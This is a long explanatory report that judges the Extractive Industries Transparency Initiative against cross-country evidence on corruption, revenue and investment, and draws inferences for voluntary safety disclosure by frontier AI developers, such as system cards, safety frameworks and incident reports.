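# Voluntary transparency standards for frontier AI developers, judged against the evidence from oil, gas and mining

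## How the EITI and AI company disclosure are meant to work

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is a voluntary international standard for disclosure in oil, gas and mining. A government that joins agrees to publish what it receives from extractive companies, and the companies working in that country publish what they pay. The initiative dates from 2003. In 2025 it had 55 implementing countries, according to EITI's *2025 Progress Report*. One of them, Burkina Faso, has since announced that it is leaving (Cassels, *Burkina Faso withdraws from EITI, creates its own oversight body*, December 2026).

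Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also publish information about their work, including which dangerous capabilities they test for, what the tests found, and some of what went wrong. Much of this disclosure began as voluntary promises. The hope in both fields is that people who must show what they do will do it better. Researchers have had two decades to test this in oil, gas and mining, and their results are mixed. The AI record is only a few years long. No published study seems to have applied the EITI evidence to AI companies, so any parallel between the two is an inference and is less certain than the findings in either field.

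### Money that vanished between company and treasury

The campaign that led to the EITI started with Angola. The country was at war and selling a great deal of oil, and Angolans had no way of knowing how much money changed hands. Human Rights Watch estimated that the government failed to account for $4.22 billion between 1997 and 2002, nearly as much as the $4.27 billion of all social spending in the country over those years, including spending through the United Nations' aid appeal. Monitoring that the government had agreed with the International Monetary Fund showed that billions of dollars from Sonangol, the state oil company, bypassed the central bank, and that the government had no procedure for reconciling hundreds of millions of dollars of discrepancies in its own oil accounts.

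In December 1999 the campaign group Global Witness released a report, *A Crude Awakening*, arguing that oil companies' secrecy helped the Angolan elite steal oil revenue. It asked the companies to "publish what they pay", which Global Witness describes as the first such proposal. BP agreed in a February 2001 letter to Global Witness, promising yearly figures for its Angolan production, its payments to Sonangol and its taxes. It had already reported a $111,689,000 "signature bonus", a lump sum paid for the rights to a single block.

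The Angolan government then threatened to cancel BP's concessions for breach of confidentiality. *A Theory of Change for the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, a study from the anti-corruption research centre U4, traces the push for an international scheme to that threat. A company that discloses alone can lose its licence to a rival that keeps quiet, but that risk disappears if every company discloses and the host government has agreed beforehand.

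Publish What You Pay, a campaign coalition that began in June 2002 and had more than 120 member organisations a year later, wanted stock exchange and accounting rules that would force companies to report their payments country by country. The British government chose a voluntary scheme instead. Tony Blair, then prime minister, announced the EITI in Johannesburg in September 2002, and a London conference adopted its founding text, the *Statement of Principles and Agreed Actions* (2003), on 17 June 2003. About 140 people from governments, companies, investors and campaign groups attended, according to EITI's *Anniversary Report 2023*. Global Witness said the United States had insisted that the scheme stay voluntary. The day before the conference, the group's oil campaigner, Gavin Hayman, said that "relying on voluntary action by industry and governments is a mistake".

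According to U4, the EITI's founders intended it partly to tame the campaigners by enrolling them in a slow, constructive process, and to protect the reputation of mostly Western companies. But the campaigners also had practical reasons to accept it. Home governments and stock exchange regulators were resisting mandatory rules, and such rules would not have covered state oil companies with no listed shares.

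Sonangol was listed as a participant in London, but the Angolan government was not and joined the EITI only in 2022. Three years later, the EITI noted that Angola's confidentiality laws still restricted disclosure of tax and payment data.

### The basic cycle

The EITI is voluntary in the sense that governments choose whether to join. Once a government has joined, the rules cover every oil, gas and mining company that makes significant payments in that country, including state-owned companies.

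The government first states publicly that it intends to implement the EITI and appoints a senior person to lead the work. Under the current rules (EITI, 2023), it must then form a multi-stakeholder group, a national committee of government, companies and civil society. Civil society here means non-governmental organisations, journalists, researchers and community groups independent of the state and the companies. Each side picks its own members, and the sides need not be equal in number. Germany gives each side five seats. According to *What is the EITI?* by D-EITI, the initiative's German branch, decisions there need either consensus or a qualified majority that leaves no side outvoted.

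The committee decides which payments are large enough to include, approves a yearly work plan and oversees the reporting. Companies and government agencies then publish their figures, broken down by project, company, agency and type of revenue. The rules allow a delay of up to two years, so figures for 2023 can appear as late as the end of 2025.

Reconciliation follows publication. It compares the payments companies report with the revenue the government reports, and explains the gaps. In the last stage, Validation, the EITI periodically assesses whether a country meets the EITI Standard. A country that does badly can be suspended or removed. By early 2026, the EITI listed eight former members that had withdrawn or been removed, including the United States.

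### Reconciliation, with an invented example

Suppose a mining company reports that it paid the finance ministry $100 million last year, and the ministry reports receiving $92 million. An outside contractor, called the Independent Administrator, collects both sets of figures and tries to explain the $8 million difference.

The company's receipts show that $3 million left its account on 30 December, and the ministry recorded it in January. Another $4 million was licence fees that the company paid to the mining agency but wrongly listed under the ministry. These bookkeeping differences account for $7 million, leaving $1 million unexplained. The administrator reports all three items with any available explanation, and the committee discusses them. The remaining $1 million could be the result of theft or a lost document, and someone with the power to investigate has to find out which, because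 reconciliation alone can't.

The method works because companies and governments keep separate records of the same payments. In the interview *Global Witness* (Schumacher, 2003), a representative of the group said that if both disclosed the payments, "we'd have both sides of the coin" and could check one against the other, as in double bookkeeping.

Comparing company and government records will miss a lot. If the contract entitled the state to $130 million but both sets of records show $100 million, the report will show no discrepancy. Nor will it show one if an official and a company have agreed on a false figure. A ministry may also receive every dollar and waste it. One of U4's interviewees in Ghana thought this was the main issue: "the problem is in the spending of the revenues".

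The EITI has also moved some way from the original exercise. Under the 2023 rules, companies and governments are expected to have their accounts credibly and independently audited. The committee can choose among several approved procedures for assuring the data, and in some circumstances it can agree that only one side needs to disclose. The EITI estimates that about 37% of the required data now comes directly from government and company systems, without a special report. This is cheaper and quicker, but several of the people U4 interviewed worried that the figures would lose credibility in some countries without a committee and independent auditors behind them.

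### What AI developers disclose, and to whom

AI disclosure comes in four main forms. In a published safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. With a model, the developer publishes a system card, also called a model card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Incident reports cover harm that a system caused or nearly caused. Developers also answer questionnaires, such as the common set of questions about how they manage risk under the G7 countries' Hiroshima process.

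Frameworks, cards and most questionnaire answers are public, but incident reports may go only to a government office. California, New York and the European Union now require some of this disclosure by law, though the developer still writes the documents and runs many of the tests they describe.

Deciding who should receive which information is harder for AI than it was for mining payments, because some of the information is itself dangerous or commercially valuable. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to divide the information among recipients. Several of the paper's authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, so the proposal is partly an industry view of what companies should report.

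| What the developer would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| Training methods, computing power, current and planned training runs, uses of the model | Governments only |
| Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Governments, other developers, independent experts |
| Safeguards, alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as intended), security and internal review | Governments, other developers, independent experts |

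Developers would receive each other's safety information only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part and prevent free-riding. Including near misses matters because existing collections omit them. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but all of them concerned tangible harm from systems already in use.

The general public does not receive the safety information. Civil society is represented by outside experts who advise governments and see much of it, but they need specialist knowledge and very good information security. These requirements are much more restrictive than those for an EITI committee, where a community group from a mining district can hold a seat. The restrictions are reasonable, since full publication could reveal how to make a pathogen, but they leave fewer people able to catch a developer in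 a false or flattering claim.

A second difference seems more basic, though it is also an inference that neither the AI nor the mining literature has tested. A mining company's payment can be reconciled with the treasury's records, but nobody else has a record to compare with a developer's statement that its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The nearest substitute is for an outsider to get access and rerun the test, or to inspect the developer's records. An external audit is a check of a developer's claims by an outside body using non-public information.

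### From disclosure to conduct

Disclosure changes conduct only if four things happen in order: someone publishes the information, someone else reads and understands it, that reader has the power to act on it or can reach a person who does, and the government or company that made the disclosure changes what it does in response.

U4 works through a version of this chain for the EITI and judges it "as fragile as its weakest link". Ghana offers examples of how it breaks. In a survey of about 3,500 Ghanaians, fewer than a third recalled hearing anything in the past year about how the country managed its resource revenues. Only 5% had heard of the Ghanaian EITI, and fewer than half of those could describe it even partly correctly. People who do find information may be unable to understand it or act on it. A civil society representative in Ghana told U4 about an oil contract on a government website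 that ordinary people could not follow. The representative could imagine going to court over a bad decision but did not have the money.

The last step can fail even when all the others succeed. Peru's EITI report for 2008 to 2010 recommended better routines for licensing data, but by 2016 neither the government nor the national committee had considered the recommendation.

U4 distinguishes three models of disclosure by who is meant to read the reports and act on them. In the "name-and-shame" model, disclosure exposes gaps and suspicious flows, and investigators or prosecutors pursue them. This requires officials who fear exposure and courts that can hold them accountable. In the "public debate" model, citizens learn where the money goes and press the government to manage it better. This model is closest to the EITI's founding principles, and it requires a public that is interested and free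 to speak. In the "technical reforms" model, the readers are civil servants, who find and fix administrative problems as they compile the report, such as two agencies keeping incompatible records. This model doesn't depend on shame or much public interest, but nobody can make the government act on a recommendation.

U4 asked 59 people at the EITI's 2019 global conference which model they preferred, and public debate came first. People it interviewed in Colombia, Ghana and the United Kingdom also tended to endorse public debate as the foundation of the EITI, but when they described changes they had seen, they tended to talk about technical reforms. These are small samples of people already involved in the EITI, so they are weak evidence of how large any effect was. Still, if insiders believe in public debate but see change come through technical reforms, the EITI may be putting its effort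 in the wrong place.

Disclosure might also work even if nobody reads it, because an official who knows that the figures will be published may decide not to steal. U4 takes this deterrent effect seriously and argues that a lack of solid evidence for it does not show a lack of impact. That is fair, but it also makes it easy for a scheme with few visible results to defend itself by claiming deterrence.

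For most of its history, the EITI did not say which chain of steps it expected to lead to its goals. In 2011 the first extensive outside evaluation, by the consultancy Scanteam, found that some of the EITI's aspirations lacked a solid theory of change, meaning an account of how an activity should lead step by step to its goal. World Bank evaluators made the same criticism that year. The EITI's board set up a working group, which looked at Indonesia, Nigeria and Tanzania and said in 2012 that it had found few signs of change resulting from EITI reports or the scheme's other products. The group published no formal report, and U4 found no further mention of it in the board's minutes after June 2012.

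The two most senior members of the EITI's secretariat, Eddie Rich and Jonas Moberg, defended its silence on how it would reach its goal in a 2015 book. "There is limited benefit in a theory of change", they wrote. They compared their work to mediation, in which parties who disagree about large aims can still agree on a next step and build trust from there. A rigid statement of goals, they argued, might scare countries off. This is quite persuasive as diplomacy, because a president with something to hide will more readily agree to publish data than to reduce corruption. But if an organisation doesn't state how it will reach its goal, neither it nor anyone else can tell slow success from failure.

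The first formal theory appeared in the secretariat's 2020 work plan, after Helen Clark became chair. The theory is that good progress on the EITI's own indicators "can contribute" to better governance and a better investment climate, and eventually to growth and less poverty. U4 points out that the theory omits how transparency would lead to these results. *Transparency in Environmental and Resource Governance*, a later journal article on the same three models, still found the EITI "largely without an explicit and proven theory" after two decades.

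Kolt and colleagues are more explicit about how AI reporting is meant to work. They expect it to raise awareness of risks, push developers towards safer practices, and give governments the information they need to regulate well. They also name the intended readers, which the EITI's vague "public" does not, and say that a government body would need security to keep secrets, technical competence to understand the reports, legal authority and resources to act on them, and independence. They concede that governments mostly have yet to build this combination. They also expect careless developers to feel pressure to catch up with careful ones, but this can work only if outsiders can verify what developers claim.

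### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case, whether it concerns an oil ministry or an AI company.

1. Who checks the disclosures? A check can mean matching two sets of books, repeating a test, or only confirming that a document exists. It also matters who pays the checker, and what the checker gets to see.
2. What part does civil society have? It may hold a vote on what gets published, or it may only read the result. In some countries its members risk arrest for commenting on it.
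3. Did compliance become box-ticking? That means meeting the formal requirements of a disclosure standard without the change in conduct it was meant to bring. Some authors call it "mock compliance".
4. Did conduct change? For a government this could be a recovered payment or a cleaner licensing process, and for an AI developer a delayed release or a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. The hard part is showing that the change would not have happened anyway.

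## What studies of the EITI across countries have found

Researchers can't easily tell from one country's history whether the EITI changed conduct, because they can't observe what that country would have done outside it. Many have therefore compared groups of countries, and a few have tried to combine the conclusions of all the studies.

### Counting verdicts

Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017), in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?*, collected 45 studies and recorded their conclusions about 11 goals. Some goals came from the EITI's own documents, others from what outside evaluators expected of it. A study could cover several goals, so there were 140 verdicts in total: 70 successes, 27 mixed results, 38 failures and 5 that were too early to call.

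Institutional goals concern the EITI's own standing, such as how many governments support it. Operational goals cover what it is supposed to produce, including regular reports and committees in which civil society has a real part. Developmental goals are the changes it is meant to bring about in a country.

| Goal | Verdicts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All institutional goals** | 53 | 38 | 72% |
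| Transparency as an accepted norm | 19 | 17 | 89% |
| Support and participation by governments | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| **All operational goals** | 57 | 25 | 44% |
| National capacity and reporting | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Civil society's part in the committees | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| Public understanding and debate | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| **All developmental goals** | 30 | 7 | 23% |
| More investment | 7 | 5 | 71% |
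| More revenue through less corruption | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Governance, sustainable development, living standards | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The EITI succeeds most often at goals whose outcome it controls. The 72% figure for institutional goals is weak evidence about conduct, since a government can join and praise transparency at a summit without collecting any more revenue. An evaluation that the EITI commissioned in 2009 reported that the scheme "is seen as a success simply by the fact that it exists".

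Clare Short, who then chaired the EITI's board, argued in 2015 that evaluators should look at what the scheme actually achieves, not at large developmental goals. Rustad and colleagues have some sympathy with this, because poverty and growth depend on many things that a disclosure scheme can't affect. The argument is fair for living standards but much weaker for corruption. Rustad and colleagues describe reducing corruption as arguably the EITI's foundational goal, even though the scheme avoided the word "corruption" so as not to put governments off.

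Only 2 of 14 verdicts on public debate were favourable, even though this was the model that EITI insiders preferred when U4 asked them. In a 2016 survey of 108 people close to the EITI, 52% said it had contributed highly to informed public debate, compared with 88% for reconciliation of payments and 20% for efficient use of revenues. Rustad and colleagues suggest that national revenue totals may mean little to people who care about a nearby mine, and that repression often leaves the public with no safe way to act on what it learns.

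Verdicts also differed by who commissioned the evaluation. Those commissioned by the EITI were favourable 73% of the time, against 52% for peer-reviewed articles and 48% for independent reports without peer review. On developmental goals, the commissioned evaluations were favourable every time and the other two groups a quarter of the time. Commissioned work made up only 11% of the material, so the 100% figure rests on very few verdicts, but Rustad and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias. They had already excluded the EITI's annual progress reports. They checked a third of those reports and found two mixed results and no failures.

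### Why a tally can't measure an effect

A tally of researchers' verdicts doesn't measure how much the EITI changed. For each goal, a case study of one country counts as much as a statistical analysis of eighty, and a barely visible improvement counts as a success just as a large one does.

A tally of study results can miss a real effect. Suppose three small studies each find that corruption fell slightly faster in member countries, but none covers enough countries to rule out chance. All three may be counted as failures, even though their combined data might show an effect. A tally can also overstate the evidence, because if ten studies rely on the same faulty corruption index, the same mistake is counted ten times.

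The material was also very uneven. Conceptual papers with a few anecdotes judged the EITI a success 63% of the time, statistical studies and opinion polls 62% of the time, and case studies about half the time. The same three researchers extended the count to 50 studies in U4's *Has the EITI been successful?* (2017) and reached much the same conclusions. They did not grade the studies by quality, and they warned readers to treat the percentages with caution.

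### Countries choose whether to join

Comparing EITI members with non-members gives a misleading measure of the initiative's effect because of self-selection. Governments choose whether to join, and those that do differ from the others even before joining.

*An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* (Fenton Villar, 2021) found large differences in 2002, before the scheme began, between 33 developing countries that later committed to it and 45 that did not. The future members typically had less than half the income per head of the others. Aid was worth 7.5% of their GDP, against 2.7% for the others. They averaged 59 on a corruption index from 0 to 100, where higher means more corrupt, while the others averaged 51.

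Some of the countries with the most to disclose did not join the EITI, as rich oil states have less need of donors' goodwill. Rustad and colleagues looked at countries where natural resources made up over 20% of the economy in 2013. Of those earning less than $1,000 per person from resources, 60% were EITI members, compared with 33% of those earning more.

Self-selection can bias results in either direction. One early study compared corruption scores for 2007 and found members more corrupt than non-members, but the members had been more corrupt before the EITI existed. In Nigeria the bias probably runs the other way. Two studies concluded that the EITI there built on reforms already under way, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the EITI with those reforms. Päivi Lujala, in *An analysis of the extractive industry transparency initiative implementation process* (2018),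 argued that evaluations must correct for selection in both the decision to commit and the decision to carry out the commitment.

Comparing AI developers that sign a voluntary pledge with those that refuse presumably has the same problem, because a company that was already careful has less to lose by signing.

### Difference-in-differences, with invented numbers

Most of the statistical studies deal with self-selection by using difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed and ignores where each started.

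Suppose members' average score on the corruption index falls from 60 in 2002 to 56 in 2016, while non-members' average falls from 50 to 48. Members are still more corrupt in 2016, but they improved by 4 points and non-members by 2. The estimated effect of the EITI is the difference, 2 points.

This can be written as ΔY = α + βD + ε, where ΔY is a country's change in score and D is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. α is the average change among non-members, β is the average change among members minus α, and ε is the part of each country's change that the equation doesn't explain. The researcher is trying to estimate β, which is −2 in the example.

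The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a long history of weak courts in member countries, and any shock that hits both groups equally, such as a worldwide recession. It doesn't remove a change that affects only members at about the time they join, such as the arrival of a reforming president who signs up to the EITI and also replaces the head of customs.

The comparison is therefore valid only if members and non-members would have changed by the same amount without the EITI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe whether this is true, but researchers can make it more plausible by choosing non-members that resemble the members, and they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the scheme began.

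### Two answers on corruption

*Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known negative result. It uses data from 1996 to 2014 to study the first 16 countries to comply with the EITI's rules. On most measures these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and no better than other countries, according to *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds* (2016), a notice announcing the study. On corruption, political stability and the rule of law, members and non-members improved at similar rates.

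Fenton Villar had two objections. First, the group of members included countries that joined late, and their short time in the scheme could dilute any effect that grows over time. Second, the measure of corruption, the World Bank's Control of Corruption index, is poorly suited to tracking change over time, because the Bank re-estimates the scale every year and cautions against comparing scores from different years.

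Fenton Villar's own study used the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines 110 questions from 17 international surveys and keeps its scale constant. It covered the 78 developing countries described above, from 2002 to 2016. The simple difference-in-differences came out much as Sovacool and colleagues would have predicted. Perceived corruption fell by 0.025 standard deviations more among members than among non-members, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely countries' scores spread around the average. Here it is about 10 points on the 100-point index.)

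Fenton Villar then adjusted the comparison group using entropy balancing, a technique that weights non-members so that their average matches the members' on ten characteristics in 2002, including income, aid, press freedom and corruption itself. Poor, aid-dependent, corrupt non-members therefore count for more than richer, cleaner ones. With these weights, the gap grew to 0.347 standard deviations and became statistically significant at the 5% level.

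That is a remarkable jump, and adding up the published figures shows where it came from.

| Change in perceived corruption, 2002–2016 (standard deviations) | Members | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-members count equally | −0.095 | −0.070 | −0.025 |
| Non-members reweighted to resemble members | −0.095 | +0.252 | −0.347 |

Members improved by the same amount in both rows, roughly 1 point out of 100 over 14 years. The comparison group changed, and it now gets worse by about 2.6 points. So the finding is mostly that members avoided a decline that similar countries suffered. This may well be a real achievement, but it is a different claim from "corruption fell in EITI countries". It also depends heavily on whether a fairly small set of poor, corrupt non-members is a good guide to what would have happened to members if they had not joined.

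Fenton Villar converts the 0.347 into a percentage. If the scores of members and reweighted non-members follow bell curves of the same shape, with the members' curve shifted 0.347 standard deviations towards less corruption, then 64% of members score better than the average non-member, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Fenton Villar calls this a marked improvement but not a transformative one, which seems about right if the estimate holds.

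The gap was slightly larger, at 0.391, for the 21 members that the EITI had judged fully compliant. The study reports this result as significant at the 1% level, but its standard error of 0.187 supports only the 5% level. The study also cannot show that compliance caused the larger gap, because the compliant countries were poorer and more dependent on aid than other members, and Fenton Villar could not build a matching group from the 12 members that had not complied.

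### A test on the years before the EITI

A placebo test applies the same method to a period when the treatment could not have had any effect. The EITI did not exist between 1997 and 2002, so any apparent effect in those years must come from something else.

The simple comparison failed this test. Between 1997 and 2002, perceived corruption rose by 0.038 standard deviations more among future members than among the other countries, a small but statistically significant difference. This undermines the assumption that the two groups were on parallel trends. With the reweighted group, the difference was 0.014 in the opposite direction and not significant. This is a good reason to prefer the reweighted result.

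It does not settle the matter, though. If the earlier drift had continued for 14 years, it would have added about 0.11 standard deviations to members' corruption. Correcting the raw gap for that gives an effect of roughly 0.13, and the rest of the 0.347 depends on the reweighting. Little divergence between the two groups in the five years before the scheme also doesn't guarantee that they would have followed the same path over the next fourteen without it.

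Fenton Villar also asked how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn the result, and found that it would need to more than double a country's likelihood of being a member. A factor that strong is possible, since a government's sincere wish to reform is unmeasured and could easily affect both membership and corruption.

The index measures how corrupt people think a country's whole public sector is, with no separate score for oil or mining. Fenton Villar defends the use of perceptions by pointing out that bribery leaves few records, and notes that joining the EITI could also correct mistaken beliefs. Zambian officials hoped it would. But joining a respected international scheme may improve a country's reputation while officials steal as much as before, so a better score on a perception index could reflect either that or a real fall in corruption.

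### Single countries give mixed results as well

Some researchers have looked for an effect one country at a time by comparing each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of non-member countries whose past scores closely track its own. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between their scores after the country joins. Fenton Villar and a colleague found that perceptions of corruption improved in Zambia after it committed to the EITI. A later study with the same method found a marginal improvement in Trinidad and Tobago and none in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru.

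Peru illustrates the disagreement. In an earlier working paper based on evidence from firms, Lorenz Etter reported a significant fall in corruption in Peru after it joined the EITI, but no such fall in Mali. Etter attributed the difference to Peru already having a functioning civil society and a government more genuinely interested in the scheme. U4 similarly concludes from the wider literature that the EITI may reduce corruption in some places, such as those with a strong civil society, but that there is little evidence of a general reduction.

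The EITI may matter most in countries with the most resource wealth. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, found evidence that membership can partly shield a country from the corruption that tends to come with mineral wealth. An average across all members could hide such an effect. But Fenton Villar looked for a similar effect and found no sign that the benefit varied with dependence on resources or grew with years of membership.

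### Better news on money

Studies of revenue and growth are newer and more favourable. Kinda (2025), in *Driving fiscal growth*, matched EITI members with similar non-members among 83 resource-rich developing countries, then used difference-in-differences to compare them from 2001 to 2017. Membership significantly raised tax revenue, and full compliance raised it further. Revenue rose from both resource taxes and other taxes.

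The gain is a little suspicious because it was so broad and began so early. Kinda dates the effect from the year a country commits to the EITI, when it usually hasn't published an EITI report, and the EITI has no obvious way to improve the collection of taxes unrelated to mining. Kinda argues that implementation improves governance generally, but the figures would look much the same if a government had joined in the middle of a wider tax reform.

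Growth also rose, at least for a while. Pafadnam (2024) studied 99 developing countries from 1995 to 2019 and estimated that the EITI added 0.69 percentage points to annual growth in income per head. That is a large effect for a disclosure scheme, but the year-by-year effects were significant only in the first, second, fifth and sixth years after joining. In the published article, *How does implementing the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) affect economic growth?*, Pafadnam gives four possible reasons why no lasting effect appeared, including that the EITI did not reduce corruption and that governments joined mainly to send a signal.

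These later studies also fix a flaw in ordinary difference-in-differences. Because countries joined the EITI in different years, the standard calculation partly compares late joiners with early ones. If the early joiners are still improving because of the EITI, the late joiners' gains look too small. Suspensions add to the problem because a country can leave the scheme and come back, as Gabon did between 2012 and 2021. Pafadnam's method instead compares countries that have just joined with countries that have not yet joined.

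The choice of method can change the results considerably. *Does implementing the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) increase resource revenue* (Pafadnam, 2026), a UNU-WIDER working paper, applies the newer approach to government income from oil, gas and mining in 83 countries from 1995 to 2019. An earlier draft, *Governance in extractive industries and resource revenue mobilization in developing countries*, used a smaller sample of 67 countries. It found that membership raised this income by 1.84 percentage points of GDP with the newer approach, compared with 1.17 with the ordinary method. Either would be a large increase, since non-members collected about 4.8% of GDP on average.

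The placebo tests in the draft do not rule out self-selection, contrary to its conclusion. None of the gaps before membership was statistically significant, but one was 0.91 percentage points, about half the size of the main effect, and the estimates were so imprecise that the tests could easily have missed a real difference of that size. There was also a jump of 0.63 points in the year a country joined, which raises the same question about timing as Kinda's result.

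Even if the extra revenue is real, it need not mean less theft. The draft attributes the gain to a better investment climate, more foreign investment and more exports, and foreign investment is also a main channel in the growth study. The government may be receiving more because companies are extracting more. That would benefit the country, but it is not the benefit that the campaigners against secrecy in Angola were seeking.

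Favourable findings are most common for investment. Sovacool and colleagues, whose results on corruption were discouraging, were among those who found a positive link between the EITI and foreign investment. A 2024 paper by Ablay Dosmaganbetov and colleagues, covering 46 resource-rich countries over two decades, found the same link, most clearly in sub-Saharan Africa and in countries that had started with little investment. Lending may benefit too. CERDI (2024), a French development research centre, found that in a country drawing 20% of its income from resources, each stage of EITI implementation was associated with private credit that was higher by about 3 percentage points of GDP.

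### A study with no comparison group

Germany's development ministry, BMZ, funded a study of corruption and investment, *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process*. It concludes that EITI membership, combined with sustained implementation, can be an effective tool against corruption, but the statistics behind this conclusion are weak.

The study compares each member country's scores in its years of membership with its scores in other years, estimating a separate result for each country from an average of about 15 yearly observations. Because it includes no non-members, improvements with other causes, such as a commodity boom or a change of government, can look like effects of the EITI. This is possible even though the study adjusts for some other indicators, such as credit ratings when the outcome is investment.

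The results for investment were significantly positive at the 5% level in 6 of 55 countries and significantly negative in 2. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 55 tests. The results for perceived corruption look better, with significant improvements in 17 of 57 countries and deteriorations in 2. That is too many to attribute to chance, but without a comparison group, the results don't show how much of the improvement also occurred in non-member countries.

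The country results only partly support the clear trend that BMZ also sees for countries with stronger implementation to improve more. Senegal and Zambia fit the trend, but of the nine countries that BMZ rates "high" on implementation, four have negative results on corruption and only two have significantly positive ones. Guyana, rated "fairly low", has one of the largest improvements of all. The summary is also unreliable in places. According to the summary, reforms in the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought no statistically significant gain in investment, but the country's gain is one of the strongest in the results table.

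The interviews are more useful, though there were few of them. Fourteen were with international experts, four were in Zambia and two were in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The two country studies therefore rest on six interviews, two of them with the EITI's own national coordinators. One interviewee said of box-ticking that "once you've checked the EITI box, it's easy for governments to let it wane".

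### Which outcomes improved, and why the studies disagree

Member countries publish more about their revenues, and they tend to attract more aid and investment. Government revenue probably rises as well, though the evidence is newer and the timing is odd. Findings on corruption depend on the comparison group. Public debate has improved in few places, and studies of general governance found no improvement after countries joined. Living standards have hardly been studied. Rustad and colleagues found one evaluation that tested health and education, and it showed no difference between members and other countries.

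This pattern fits the idea that the EITI works partly as a signal. A government gets credit from donors and investors for joining and can put off the harder changes. Sovacool and a colleague found that Liberia and Azerbaijan were doing slightly better before they reached compliance in 2009 than afterwards. They argue that both governments had a reputation to protect while trying to qualify, but faced little risk of losing the status once they had it, because the EITI wanted to increase its number of compliant members. If they are right, a voluntary scheme has the most influence over a candidate just before admitting it.

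Some of the disagreement on corruption comes from the indices. Fenton Villar reports that they correlate above 0.9 on which countries are more corrupt, but below 0.5 on whether a given country is getting better or worse, which is what a study of change has to measure. When Fenton Villar repeated the analysis with three older indices, most of the estimates still pointed towards less corruption, but their statistical significance varied with the index and the definition of a member.

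The start of "membership" is hard to define because countries took an average of 2.8 years to get from a public commitment to candidate status and another 4.3 years to reach compliance. Two researchers can therefore date it about seven years apart for the same country. Most of the evidence also concerns an earlier version of the EITI with a narrower scope, since Fenton Villar's data end in 2016, just as the EITI began to overhaul its rules and its checks on members, and Kinda's end in 2017.

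Better data on the extractive sector would help more than another general index. In 2017, U4 recommended that evaluators measure corruption in oil, gas and mining separately, and noted that no study had tested whether the EITI increases the state's share of resource revenue. Pafadnam's work comes close to testing this, but it measures revenue relative to the size of the economy, a ratio that can rise when a country sells more oil on the same bad terms.

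## How the EITI checks its members

Several of the statistical studies compare "compliant" countries with other members. At the end of Validation, the EITI's Board judges whether a country is compliant. The meaning of that judgement depends on what evidence the Board sees and how it turns that evidence into a result, and the EITI has changed both several times.

### From the evidence file to the Board's decision

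The second part of the EITI Standard (EITI, 2025) sets out the current procedure. A new member must start its first Validation within two and a half years of joining. The national committee oversees the collection of evidence in Board-approved templates, with links to public documents and copies of unpublished ones, such as the committee's minutes. The country bears the burden of proof, though the EITI's international secretariat in Oslo helps it prepare.

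Before the start date, the secretariat publishes a call for views on how well government, companies and civil society are taking part. Its Validation team then reads the file and the responses, and drafts an assessment of each requirement. The team can hold online interviews, but it visits the country only in exceptional cases.

The committee has four weeks to comment on the draft and add evidence. The secretariat gives priority to comments that the whole committee has agreed, although it is supposed to allow for members who couldn't get their views into the joint submission. If a single organisation reports a new development, the secretariat passes it to the Board's Validation Committee but leaves it out of its own assessment. This is awkward for a campaign group with a complaint about the government, which also sits on the committee.

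The Validation Committee reviews all the papers, sometimes with an outside expert, and recommends a result to the Board. The Board's 20 members represent governments, companies and civil society, and decide by consensus. The papers stay confidential until the Board decides.

The people who check a country work for the organisation that helped it prepare, and member governments have seats on the Board that decides the result. This is closer to peer review than to an external audit. Campaigners also sit on the Board, which makes a whitewash harder, but a country that dislikes the result can appeal to the same Board.

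After the decision, the country gets a list of corrective actions and a date for its next Validation, two to five years away depending on its score. The Board suspends a country that scores below 50 out of 100 overall. It also suspends one that scores "poor" or worse on the participation of government, companies or civil society, whatever its overall score. Azerbaijan's suspension in 2017 was over civil society. The Board can also suspend a country for publishing data late. It delists a country, ending its membership, if the country does not fix the problem in time or repeatedly fails to make progress. A delisted country can reapply at any time.

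Countries can get more time only in exceptional circumstances, and the Board doesn't always accept their reasons. Nigeria asked to postpone its 2026 Validation by a year because it lacked money, but the Board refused and kept the start date of 1 July (Addeh, 2026, *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request*).

### How Senegal scored 89 points

The EITI gives a country 0, 25, 50, 70, 90 or 100 points for each requirement that applies to it. A score of 90 means that the country has done everything required and fulfilled the requirement's purpose, 70 means that minor technical gaps remain, and 50 means that it has only partly fulfilled the purpose. A country that has improved since its last Validation without reaching the next grade can receive 10 extra points.

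The EITI groups the requirements into three components: outcomes and impact, stakeholder engagement, and transparency. It averages the scores within each component, then averages the three results. A country can earn up to three bonus points on top of that average for using the EITI to address priorities such as corruption and revenue collection.

The Board applied this formula to Senegal in March 2026 and published the full scorecard in *Décision du Conseil d'administration de l'ITIE concernant le résultat de la Validation du Sénégal* (2026).

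| Component | Requirements scored | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and impact | 4 | 92.5 |
| Stakeholder engagement | 4 | 87.5 |
| Transparency | 23 | 81 |
| **Average of the three** | | **87** |
| Bonus | | 2 |
| **Overall ("very good")** | | **89** |

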